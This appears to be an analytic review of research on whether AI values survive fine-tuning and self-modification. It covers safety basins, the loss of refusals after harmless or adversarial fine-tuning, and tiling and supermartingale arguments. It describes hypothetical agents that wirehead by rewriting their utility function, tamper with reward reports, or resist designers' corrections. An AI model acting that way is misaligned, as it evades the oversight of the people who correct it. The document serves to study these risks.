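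For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are safe for changes of scale 0.01. If every sampled direction is safe, 44 samples are enough to support this claim, because $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one direction in a million is dangerous would take about 4.6 million samples, all of them safe. Even that would not rule out a cliff, since a random draw has practically no chance of hitting one particular direction among billions of dimensions.

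Chen and colleagues compared benign, ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, and found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst direction, while the other two move them in less harmful directions. How long a model stays in its basin therefore depends more on what it learns next than on the basin's average width.

Chen and colleagues also measured the landscape by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the correct answers. It stayed smooth where the benchmark scores collapsed, so part of the collapse may come from the scoring. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, so a gradual change in probabilities can flip many answers within a short distance in weight space.

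In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get a direction that developers could use as a guide, which they called the alignment direction. An aligned model remained safe when its weights were moved a long way along this direction, but became unsafe after a short move in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful data takes. They call the safe region a narrow safety basin.

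Yang and colleagues attribute the danger to movement at right angles to the alignment direction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found models to be safe. Yang and colleagues' penalty on movement away from the alignment direction was still effective. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it cut the share of harmful outputs from 17.6% to 4.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task.

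### How harmless training can curve towards danger

Fine-tuning on harmless data can move a model in dangerous directions, which is puzzling if those directions are so rare. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

They measure an aspect of alignment by how probable the model finds a set of reference responses, such as polite refusals. The alignment loss $\Delta u$ is the average drop in the logarithm of that probability. They assume that the aligned model $\theta^*$ reproduces the reference responses perfectly, so a small change in weights $\Delta\theta$ has no first-order effect:

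$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changing the weights in each direction affects the model's output probabilities on the alignment data. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues begin with a null model in which fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $\eta$ in a random direction. With $n$ weights, the expected loss is approximately

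$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. If there are $d$ sensitive directions, a random step has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in them. For 1,000 sensitive directions among seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. The null model accounts for the wide basin in random directions, but it also implies that harmless fine-tuning should be safe. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 steps on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals.

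They propose that fine-tuning starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bends towards them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$, $\nabla g$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and $P$ the projection onto the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and all the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
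- Initial orthogonality: the gradient hardly points in the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
- Curvature coupling: the path accelerates into the sensitive directions, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\| \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time $t$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

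The first term is the initial velocity, which barely touches the sensitive directions. The second is the acceleration. Once it outweighs what little of the velocity does point that way, the movement in sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. The alignment loss is half the square of this movement, so it grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

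When the gradient points towards the sensitive directions from the start, the movement is proportional to $t$ and the loss to $t^2$.

An invented example with two weights shows how the bending works. Suppose alignment depends only on $y$, with $\Delta u = \lambda y^2/2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x + cxy$. At the starting point $(0,0)$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is $(-1, 0)$, so training first increases $x$ and leaves $y$ alone, and a developer who checked only this gradient would find nothing wrong. But the slope of the loss in the $y$ direction is $cx$, so as $x$ grows, training also moves $y$ away from zero. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $-ct^2/2$, and the alignment loss is about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$.

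The general proof has a gap. Its quadratic formula for $\Delta u$ may be off by as much as a multiple of $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The inequality that Springer and colleagues derive therefore does not guarantee any loss early in training, the period the law is about. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic. The $t^4$ law is a plausible account of what curvature can do, but Springer and colleagues' description of alignment loss as structurally inevitable is too strong without a complete proof and evidence that real fine-tuning meets all three conditions.

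### Why this is drift and not rare escape

If the model leaves the value-preserving set when the alignment loss reaches a margin $m$, the law gives an exit time of about

$$t_{\text{exit}} = \left(\frac{8m}{\gamma^2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

This formula is deterministic. If $\gamma$ varied by 20% between runs, the exit time would vary by only about 10%, whereas with a constant escape rate the standard deviation of the exit time is about as large as its mean. As with the steadily shifting goals in the first section, the hazard is close to zero for most of the run and then rises steeply. Models that have not yet left the safe region are still moving towards its edge, so they do not settle into a quasi-stationary distribution.

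Wider margins help much less against drift than against noise. Under drift, doubling the margin $m$ lengthens the exit time by 19%, and the margin must be sixteen times as wide to double the exit time. When Gaussian noise drives the escape, doubling the barrier squares the exit time.

Early measurements can also lead developers to overestimate how long the margin will last. Suppose that one round of fine-tuning uses up 0.01% of the margin, and each later round continues along the same path. Under the $t^4$ law, the margin would run out in the tenth round, whereas a developer who assumed that every round used up the same amount would expect it to last 10,000 rounds.

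| Rounds | Share of margin used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 8 | 41% |
| 10 | 100% |

This calculation assumes that each round pushes the weights in the same direction. If each round used unrelated data, the drift within a round might act like a random kick over many rounds. If some force also pulled the weights back between kicks, the escape rate per round could again be constant. Drift within a single run therefore does not rule out metastability over many rounds. Experiments with chains of updates, discussed later, provide more direct evidence.

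### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues' experiments support parts of their theory but don't test the time law. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues dominate, as low-rank sensitivity requires. They then fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had another model rate the replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the average ratings after fine-tuning that updated all the weights.

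| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests with full answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

How dangerous a fine-tuning dataset is can depend on the model. Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems damaged the Qwen model nearly as much as openly harmful data did, but changed the LLaMA model only slightly.

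To explain such differences, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, which uses the Fisher matrix to measure the size of the actual weight change. With one exception, the score was higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. The score worked less well for LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Calculating the score requires the finished weight change, so developers can use it as a warning before deployment but not before training.

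None of these measurements shows how the loss grows with time. The experiments did not estimate $\gamma$, because doing so takes too much computation for large models, and did not check whether the first gradients were nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions. A high overlap score could come from either a $t^2$ or a $t^4$ process. A direct test would be to save the model every few steps and plot alignment loss against time on log-log axes, where the two processes would have slopes of 2 and 4.

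It is also unclear whether the sensitive directions are specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models, taking candidate directions from the weight changes that alignment had produced. Updates along these directions had unusually strong effects, but they strengthened both useful and harmful behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data and then removed the part of the update along these directions, harmfulness and mathematical skill both fell.

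Springer and colleagues define sensitive directions differently and do not require them to affect only safety, so these results do not refute their work. But the results do make a simple defence unlikely, because if the directions that matter for refusal also matter for learning mathematics, a developer cannot block changes along them without losing some of the benefit of the new training.

### Lost refusals that are easy to restore

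In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when refusal fails. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse every harmful request in their test, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instructions. In the worst case, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 85.7%. Randomly chosen instructions were enough to weaken refusal. Selecting examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage in most cases, but the attack success rate still exceeded 50%.

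They argue that a model first detects that a request is harmful and then, in its last layers, turns that detection into a refusal. They argue that fine-tuning disrupts the second step and leaves the first largely intact. To test this, they copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one as it began its reply. This restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing over complying.

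Safe behaviour was similarly easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. Neither the safe nor the unsafe state was long-lived, since 100 examples were enough to leave the first and ten were enough to leave the second.

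Guo and colleagues also found that the sensitive directions change as a model trains. Alignment training had reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues for safety by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then multiplied the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer by 11. Measurements of the sensitive directions made before fine-tuning may therefore soon be out of date.

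LoRA delayed the loss of safety but did not prevent it. Attacks on the standard Llama model succeeded 2.4% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the rates were 75.4% and 71.2%. The slow rise with LoRA looks more like accumulating drift than a small constant chance of collapse.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

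All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those it can confirm are correct. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming with each method and tested 15 aspects of alignment before and after. They treated a change as negligible if a statistical test showed it was smaller than five percentage points.

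| Result | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of shift | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clear shifts | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Shifts shown to be negligible | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Undecided | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Each of the 60 results is one score for one model, averaged over the two subjects. Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 of them improved and 30 worsened, so these figures measure change, whether good or bad. The shifts mostly built up during training. One model's instruction-following score was 7.4 points below its starting value at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points below at the last. Some other scores partly recovered, but the model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point.

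Another difference between the two methods was that only the reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original. When Elcock and colleagues added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning of two models, the average shift, measured on a more detailed set of scores, fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points at the strongest setting. The penalty may therefore account for part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

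Such a penalty supplies the restoring force that a flat safety basin lacks, which makes metastability more plausible. But the force pulls towards whichever model the developer uses as the reference. If each round uses the previous round's model, nothing pulls the system back to the original. Over ten rounds, shifts of 1.53 points each in the same direction would add up to about 15 points, whereas shifts in random directions would typically leave the score about five points from where it started.

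### Refusal is a narrow proxy for values

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only a small part of what people mean by its values. In Guo and colleagues' account, a fine-tuned model can still recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, so counting this as a loss of goals may overstate what changed. Refusal tests can also understate the change, since a model could refuse every request for weapon designs and still have become more willing to deceive its users or resist correction.

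Elcock and colleagues tested 15 aspects of model behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user, acceptance of correction and power-seeking, and found that fine-tuning changed them by different amounts. If a model must pass every test to be in the value-preserving set, a developer who tracked only refusal would not notice a model leaving the set when it failed a different test first.

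## Whether a self-modifying agent chooses to keep its goals

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the training data, and the model's own goals had no influence on the choice. An agent that rewrites itself does influence what it becomes. In the transition kernel, $a(x,y)$ was the probability that a system in state $x$ accepts a proposed move to state $y$. For an agent that accepts only the rewrites it expects to benefit from,

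$$a(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_x(y) > V_x(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V_x(y)$ is the value that the agent in state $x$ expects from becoming $y$. Omohundro argued that such an agent would refuse to replace its goals. Whether it does depends on how it calculates $V_x$, and how accurately.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can replace their utility function or their policy (the rule that selects their actions) at every step, so each step can be a round of self-modification. The utility function $u$ gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The agent values a plan by its expected discounted utility,

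$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right],$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If the agent may change along the way, this formula is ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of reading it.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow |
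|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future version's | Present or future |
| Ignorant | The present version's | The present version's |
| Realistic | The present version's | The future version's |

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent types the command because its new utility function will give the maximum score to whatever happens next. If the agent discovers such a bug with probability $d$ per round, its escape rate is $d$, and more capable agents would probably have a higher $d$. Reversing the change could be difficult. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the new version cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

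An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Its preferences give it no reason to leave the value-preserving set or to stay in it. The escape rate depends on how often its ordinary actions alter it and what share of those alterations do harm, so any barrier to escape is purely entropic.

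A realistic agent rejects the command because its goal is still to win and it predicts that its altered successor would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that this protection lasts forever. If the present version acts optimally by the original utility function, any successor that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected score than the present policy, so the agent does not choose it. The next version is therefore also optimal by the original utility function, and the argument repeats. If the value-preserving set contains the versions that act optimally by the original function, the probability of leaving it is zero in every round.

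Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that rewrites itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe no matter how it breaks ties. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its current utility function.

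The protection has limits even for a perfect reasoner. It covers only the histories that result from the agent's own choices, so a successor might behave badly if a hardware fault made it take an action it had not chosen. The agent might also tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, which changes the agent's observations but not its utility function. A realistic agent also resists its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function, and its escape rate is zero even for changes they want.

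### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do and always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed these assumptions by allowing four imperfections. An agent may choose actions up to $\epsilon$ worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. For each imperfection, they calculated the most value the agent could be losing after $t$ steps of possible self-modification.

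Only imperfect choice produces a loss that can grow with time. The agent's first version judges everything from step 1, where a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If it tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$, the loss at step $t$ can therefore be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is all the value there is. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent can lose at most 0.01 out of 100 at the start, 1.5 after 500 steps, and everything after 917. Halving $\epsilon$ would postpone total loss by only 69 steps.

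This deterioration requires successors that choose much less carefully than the first version. If every version stayed within $\epsilon$ of the best available action, no version would lose more than $\epsilon$. But the first version has little reason to require this, because it gives very little weight to the distant steps at which a careless successor would do the most harm.

Agents with the other three imperfections still choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never accept a rewrite that looks worse to them, and their later versions make no worse mistakes than the first. This constant loss can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 out of 100. For an error of 0.01 in beliefs, Tětek and colleagues' bound on the loss is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

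Their formula for imperfect choice also limits how likely the agent is to have left the value-preserving set. Let the set contain the versions that lose less than $m$. Since the average loss at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{outside the set at step } t) \le \frac{\epsilon}{m\,\gamma^{\,t-1}}.$$

With the same numbers and $m = 10$, this probability is at most 0.3% after 100 steps and 15% after 500. After about 690 steps, the upper bound exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

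A worst case gives no information about typical agents, so these results don't provide an escape rate. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend building probabilistic models of self-modification, perhaps with methods from statistical physics. They also assume that an agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, which makes the worst case more severe.

An example adapted from theirs shows how a small expected loss can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose a rewrite changes the agent's behaviour only if a rare event, with probability 0.0001, happens next. If it does, the agent acts badly forever and loses 99 out of 100. The expected loss is 0.0099, so an agent that tolerates an expected loss of 0.01 could accept the rewrite.

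### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wanted no such tolerance could demand proof that its successor will serve its goals. But a successor worth building is usually more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor cannot list the successor's actions and check each one. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem using agents that "tile", meaning that their design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor.

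The most obvious design fails, for the following reason:

1. The agent acts only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system $T$.
3. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it must also show that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe.
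5. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

The agent could check any particular proof its successor showed it, but it cannot approve in advance all the proofs the successor might find. It therefore cannot trust even an exact copy of its own reasoning.

One way out is to give each successor a weaker formal system, which the parent's system can prove reliable. But each successor can then prove less than its parent, and a chain that starts $n$ levels up runs out after $n$ successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two other solutions, both with strange side effects. In one, the agents trust their successors but believe that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, contains a contradiction. In the other, trust depends on an unknown number that falls by one with each successor. The designer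 can make this number as large as desired, but the agent can never prove that the number is still above zero.

The obstacle threatens the agent's values indirectly, when the agent relaxes its acceptance rule to make progress. An agent that kept strictly to the rule would reject the successor and stay as it was, so the rule would never let it leave the value-preserving set.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended an earlier proof that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove certain convenient properties of their environment. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, which made a different approach possible.

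### Tiling without proofs

An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would be in. It therefore carries out any threat that was worth committing to in advance. This removes one of Omohundro's reasons for an agent to change its goals, which is to make its threats credible.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns this idea into tiling theorems, which it describes as "mathematical sketches". The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If the environment rewards only behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But a powerful agent cannot plan its response to every possible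 situation in a single calculation.

An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but harder to prove things about. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, even though it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that no such coordination problems arise.

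Demski and colleagues also assume that a rewrite changes the agent's response to only one observation and forces no further rewrites. This matters for value stability over many rounds because it excludes chains of self-modification, in which errors would have the most room to accumulate. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move without knowing the move.

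A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this last requirement. An error of $\epsilon$ in the agent's estimate adds at most $\epsilon$ to its preference for modifying itself, and under further conditions the average error tends to zero as the agent learns. The one-observation limit remains, and a vanishing average error may not be enough to preserve values forever. If such errors led to a hazard of $1/(k+1)$ in round $k$, the average hazard would tend to zero, but the probability of surviving $n$ rounds would be $1/(n+1)$, which also tends to zero.

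The updateless results show that Löb's theorem need not stop an agent from trusting its successors, but they do not yet cover an agent that has limited computing power and makes extensive changes to itself. Demski has since shifted towards conditions closer to those in the leading laboratories. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, the new work models human scientific progress and AI progress as two learning systems and studies when one should trust the other.

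### Chains of approved changes

Even if each version approves its successor for good reasons, the original might object to the eventual result. Suppose the agent's goals are represented as a direction in a plane, and every available rewrite makes the agent 2% more effective but turns its goals by 8.1 degrees, always the same way. A version that is $E$ times as effective as the original, with goals at angle $\theta$ to the original's, is worth $E\cos\theta$ by the original goals.

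Each version values its successor at $1.02 \times \cos 8.1° = 1.0098$ times its own worth, about 1% more, so it approves the modification. The results look very different when judged by the original goals.

| Rewrites so far | Latest version's worth by its predecessor's goals (predecessor = 1) | Latest version's worth by the original goals (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.010 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.999 |
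| 5 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 1.01 | −0.16 |

The original agent would welcome the first rewrite but reject the second, which the agent produced by the first rewrite approves. After 12 rewrites, the agent is 27% more effective and works slightly against the original goals.

The damage occurs because the rewrites all turn the goals in the same direction. If each rewrite turned them clockwise or anticlockwise at random, their average agreement with the original goals would still halve in 69 rounds. But effectiveness would grow faster than agreement fell, so the average worth, measured by the original goals, would rise.

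A perfectly realistic agent would avoid this trap by looking ahead and either refusing the first rewrite or accepting it only on terms that ruled out the second. An agent that looks only one round ahead approves every step, and one that discounts the future steeply might do the same. Scoring every proposal by the original goals would stop the chain at the second rewrite, provided that the first rewrite preserved those goals and something able to apply them.

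People who approve an AI system's rewrites could make the same mistake. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries that they may stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer notes that even experienced judges tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk. Handing alignment research over to AI would not solve this, because people would do no more alignment work after building the system that does the research. Human judgement would then apply only to the start of a chain of rewrites.

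### Whether capable agents would prevent drift

Some researchers expect almost any sufficiently capable agent to prevent changes to its values. Such an agent can foresee a chain like the one above, and its present goals give it a strong reason to prevent that chain. It can also develop better methods of checking its successors. On this view, the hazard falls as the agent improves, and the mistakes that Tětek and colleagues describe matter mainly in the early rounds.

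Others think that this argument protects, at most, the central goal of a trained agent. Such an agent may have many loosely connected motivations instead of one utility function, and those active when it designs a successor may differ from those active in its ordinary work. Similarly, people who write moral philosophy leave out fun, though they care about it every day. Skills such as building tools persist because they are useful to every successor. Usefulness does not preserve concern for human beings in the same way, and each version of the agent may understand that concern differently. The agent might even notice its values changing and regard the change as moral progress.

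Part of this disagreement is about what belongs in the value-preserving set. Suppose an agent has 20 separate values, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being lost per round. Any one value lasts 200 rounds on average, but the chance of losing at least one is 9.5% per round, so the full set lasts only about ten rounds on average. An agent could guard its central goal well and still soon lose something its designers cared about.

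The formal results support the optimistic side only for agents that already have an explicit utility function and foresee the effects of their rewrites. They do not show that training produces such agents. The pessimistic side relies mostly on analogies with human psychology, which give no estimate of the hazard.

A falling hazard would preserve the original values only if it fell early enough. If it started at 5% and halved every round, the original values would have a 90% chance of surviving forever. If it stayed at 5% for 50 rounds before the agent learned to protect its goals, they would have only an 8% chance of lasting that long. In the other 92% of cases, the agent would by then have different values and would use its new abilities to protect those.

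## Repair and acceptance tests that limit the total risk

If the escape rate is constant, however low, a system that keeps modifying itself will eventually lose its original values. If the hazard halves every round, as in the previous section, its sum over all future rounds is finite, so this loss is not certain. Repair and testing might also keep the total risk finite.

### When the total risk is finite

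If every hazard $h_k$ is below one, the chance of surviving forever is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-h_k),$$

which is positive exactly when the sum $h_1 + h_2 + \cdots$ is finite. Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the chance of survival is at most $e^{-(h_1+h_2+\cdots)}$, so an infinite sum makes it zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some round $N$ add up to less than one half. The system then has some chance of getting through the first $N$ rounds, and at least an even chance of surviving all the rest.

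| Hazard in round $k$ | Survival for 10 rounds | For 1,000 rounds | For 1 million rounds | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(k+1)^2$ | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $1/(k+1)$ | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |

The hazards $1/(k+1)^2$ and $1/(k+1)$ both approach zero, but only $1/(k+1)^2$ falls fast enough for its total over all rounds to stay finite. The constant hazard looks by far the safest after ten rounds, even though its total also grows without limit, so a short record is weak evidence of long-run survival.

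In the three-state example, the hazard settles to a constant because the same few states and probabilities recur forever. For the total hazard to be finite, something has to change. The system could keep moving into safer states, someone could keep improving the process that modifies it, or repair could make it impossible to leave the value-preserving set.

### The supermartingale proposal

In the 2013 discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant pointed out that failure risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on total less than 2% (the chance of surviving all of them is 98.9%). Another asked why independent risks would fall like this, and thought it implausible that people or weaker AIs would solve enough problems for the system in time. Someone replied by comparing the AI to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before it began to grow almost continually.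 Even if the risks did fall this way, confirming it would be hard, because each round would need ten times as many failure-free trials as the one before.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, suggested using a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Let $V_k \ge 0$ be a Lyapunov function, a score for how far the system is from its intended values after round $k$, and suppose the values count as lost when the score reaches $c$. If $V$ is a supermartingale, then

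$$\Pr(V \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \frac{V_0}{c}.$$

This holds because the expected final score is still at most $V_0$ if we freeze the score the first time it reaches $c$. If the score reaches $c$ with probability $p$, those cases contribute at least $pc$ to the expectation, so $pc \le V_0$. A system that starts at 0.01 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1, however many times it modifies itself.

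This can hold even if many rounds do harm. Suppose each round doubles $V$ with probability one third and halves it with probability two thirds, which leaves its expected value unchanged. If $V$ starts at 1/128, its chance of ever reaching 1 is exactly 1/128, or about 0.8%. In most systems $V$ moves toward zero, and the smaller it gets, the more doublings it would need to reach 1, so the hazards have a finite sum.

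Benja Fallenstein, another participant, illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls a share $X$ of the universe's resources and dies out if $X$ ever falls to zero. If its expected share never falls, so that $1-X$ is a supermartingale, its chance of surviving forever is at least its present share. But Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem. The condition describes a system with a positive chance of never failing, without giving a method for building one.

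Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests a decision rule under which an AI could take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Its designers could combine the danger to humanity and the AI's ignorance of what people want into one score, and allow only actions that do not raise the expected score.

Yudkowsky replied that he could not see where the statistical guarantees would come from. Testing could provide them only if the test cases and later cases were independent draws from the same distribution. Otherwise, every change of context would break the guarantee. Another participant objected that not all statistical tests need this assumption. The article *context disaster* uses barrels to illustrate the difficulty. Random draws from one barrel support a statistical guarantee about future draws from that barrel. They may also be informative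 about a similar barrel, but they guarantee nothing about it.

The supermartingale condition also requires $V$ to stay at zero once it gets there, because any chance of rising would put its expected next value above zero. This means that nothing could disturb a system that matched its intended values perfectly. Real retraining brings new data and new errors however good the present system is, so a realistic model needs disturbances that don't disappear as $V$ approaches zero.

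### Repair against repeated disturbance

Suppose that in each round repair removes a fraction $a$ of the distance from the intended values, and the disturbance then adds at most $b$:

$$V_{k+1} \le (1-a)V_k + b.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives

$$V_n \le \frac{b}{a} + (1-a)^n\left(V_0 - \frac{b}{a}\right),$$

so a system that starts below $b/a$ can never rise above it. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.01$, the ceiling is 0.05. If the values count as lost at 0.2, the system never loses them and its escape rate is zero. Without repair, the same disturbances could carry it from zero to 0.2 in 20 rounds.

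The guarantee depends on how strong repair is relative to disturbance. With $b = 0.05$, the ceiling would be 0.25, and eight disturbances of the maximum size could carry the system from zero past 0.2. The eight would look alike, so examining any one of them would not reveal that the total was heading out of bounds.

Developers are more likely to know the average size of a disturbance than its maximum. If the inequality holds only on average, the expected distance still settles at or below $b/a$, but individual systems can go much further than that. For example, suppose the disturbance is usually just under 0.01 but is 0.2 once in 10,000 rounds. The average is still 0.01, and repair removes 20% of the distance per round, so the system usually stays near 0.05. But the large disturbance takes it to the boundary in a single round. The hazard is 0.0001 per round, and the values last 10,000 rounds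 on average. The system is metastable because this is much longer than the few rounds it takes to recover from ordinary disturbances.

| What is known about each round | What follows |
|---|---|
| Expected distance never rises | Total risk is at most $V_0/c$, over any number of rounds |
| Repair always outweighs disturbance near the boundary | The system never leaves the set |
| Repair outweighs disturbance on average | The system usually stays close, but rare escapes can continue forever |

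Most real systems probably belong in the bottom row, because a developer can rarely prove that no disturbance will exceed a fixed size. Stronger repair would still help by keeping the system further from the boundary, so that only larger and rarer disturbances could push it out.

### Goals that settle and goals that regrow

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed giving an AI an extra goal about how its other goals change. This metagoal tells the system to modify itself so that each change in its goals is smaller than the one before by a factor $c < 1$:

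$$d(G_{t+N}, G_t) < c\, d(G_t, G_{t-N}),$$

where $G_t$ is the set of goals at time $t$, $N$ is the interval between comparisons and $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are. If the system succeeded every time, the changes would form a geometric series, and all of them together could move the goals by at most the first change divided by $1-c$. With a first change of 0.01 and $c = 0.9$, the goals would never move further than 0.1.

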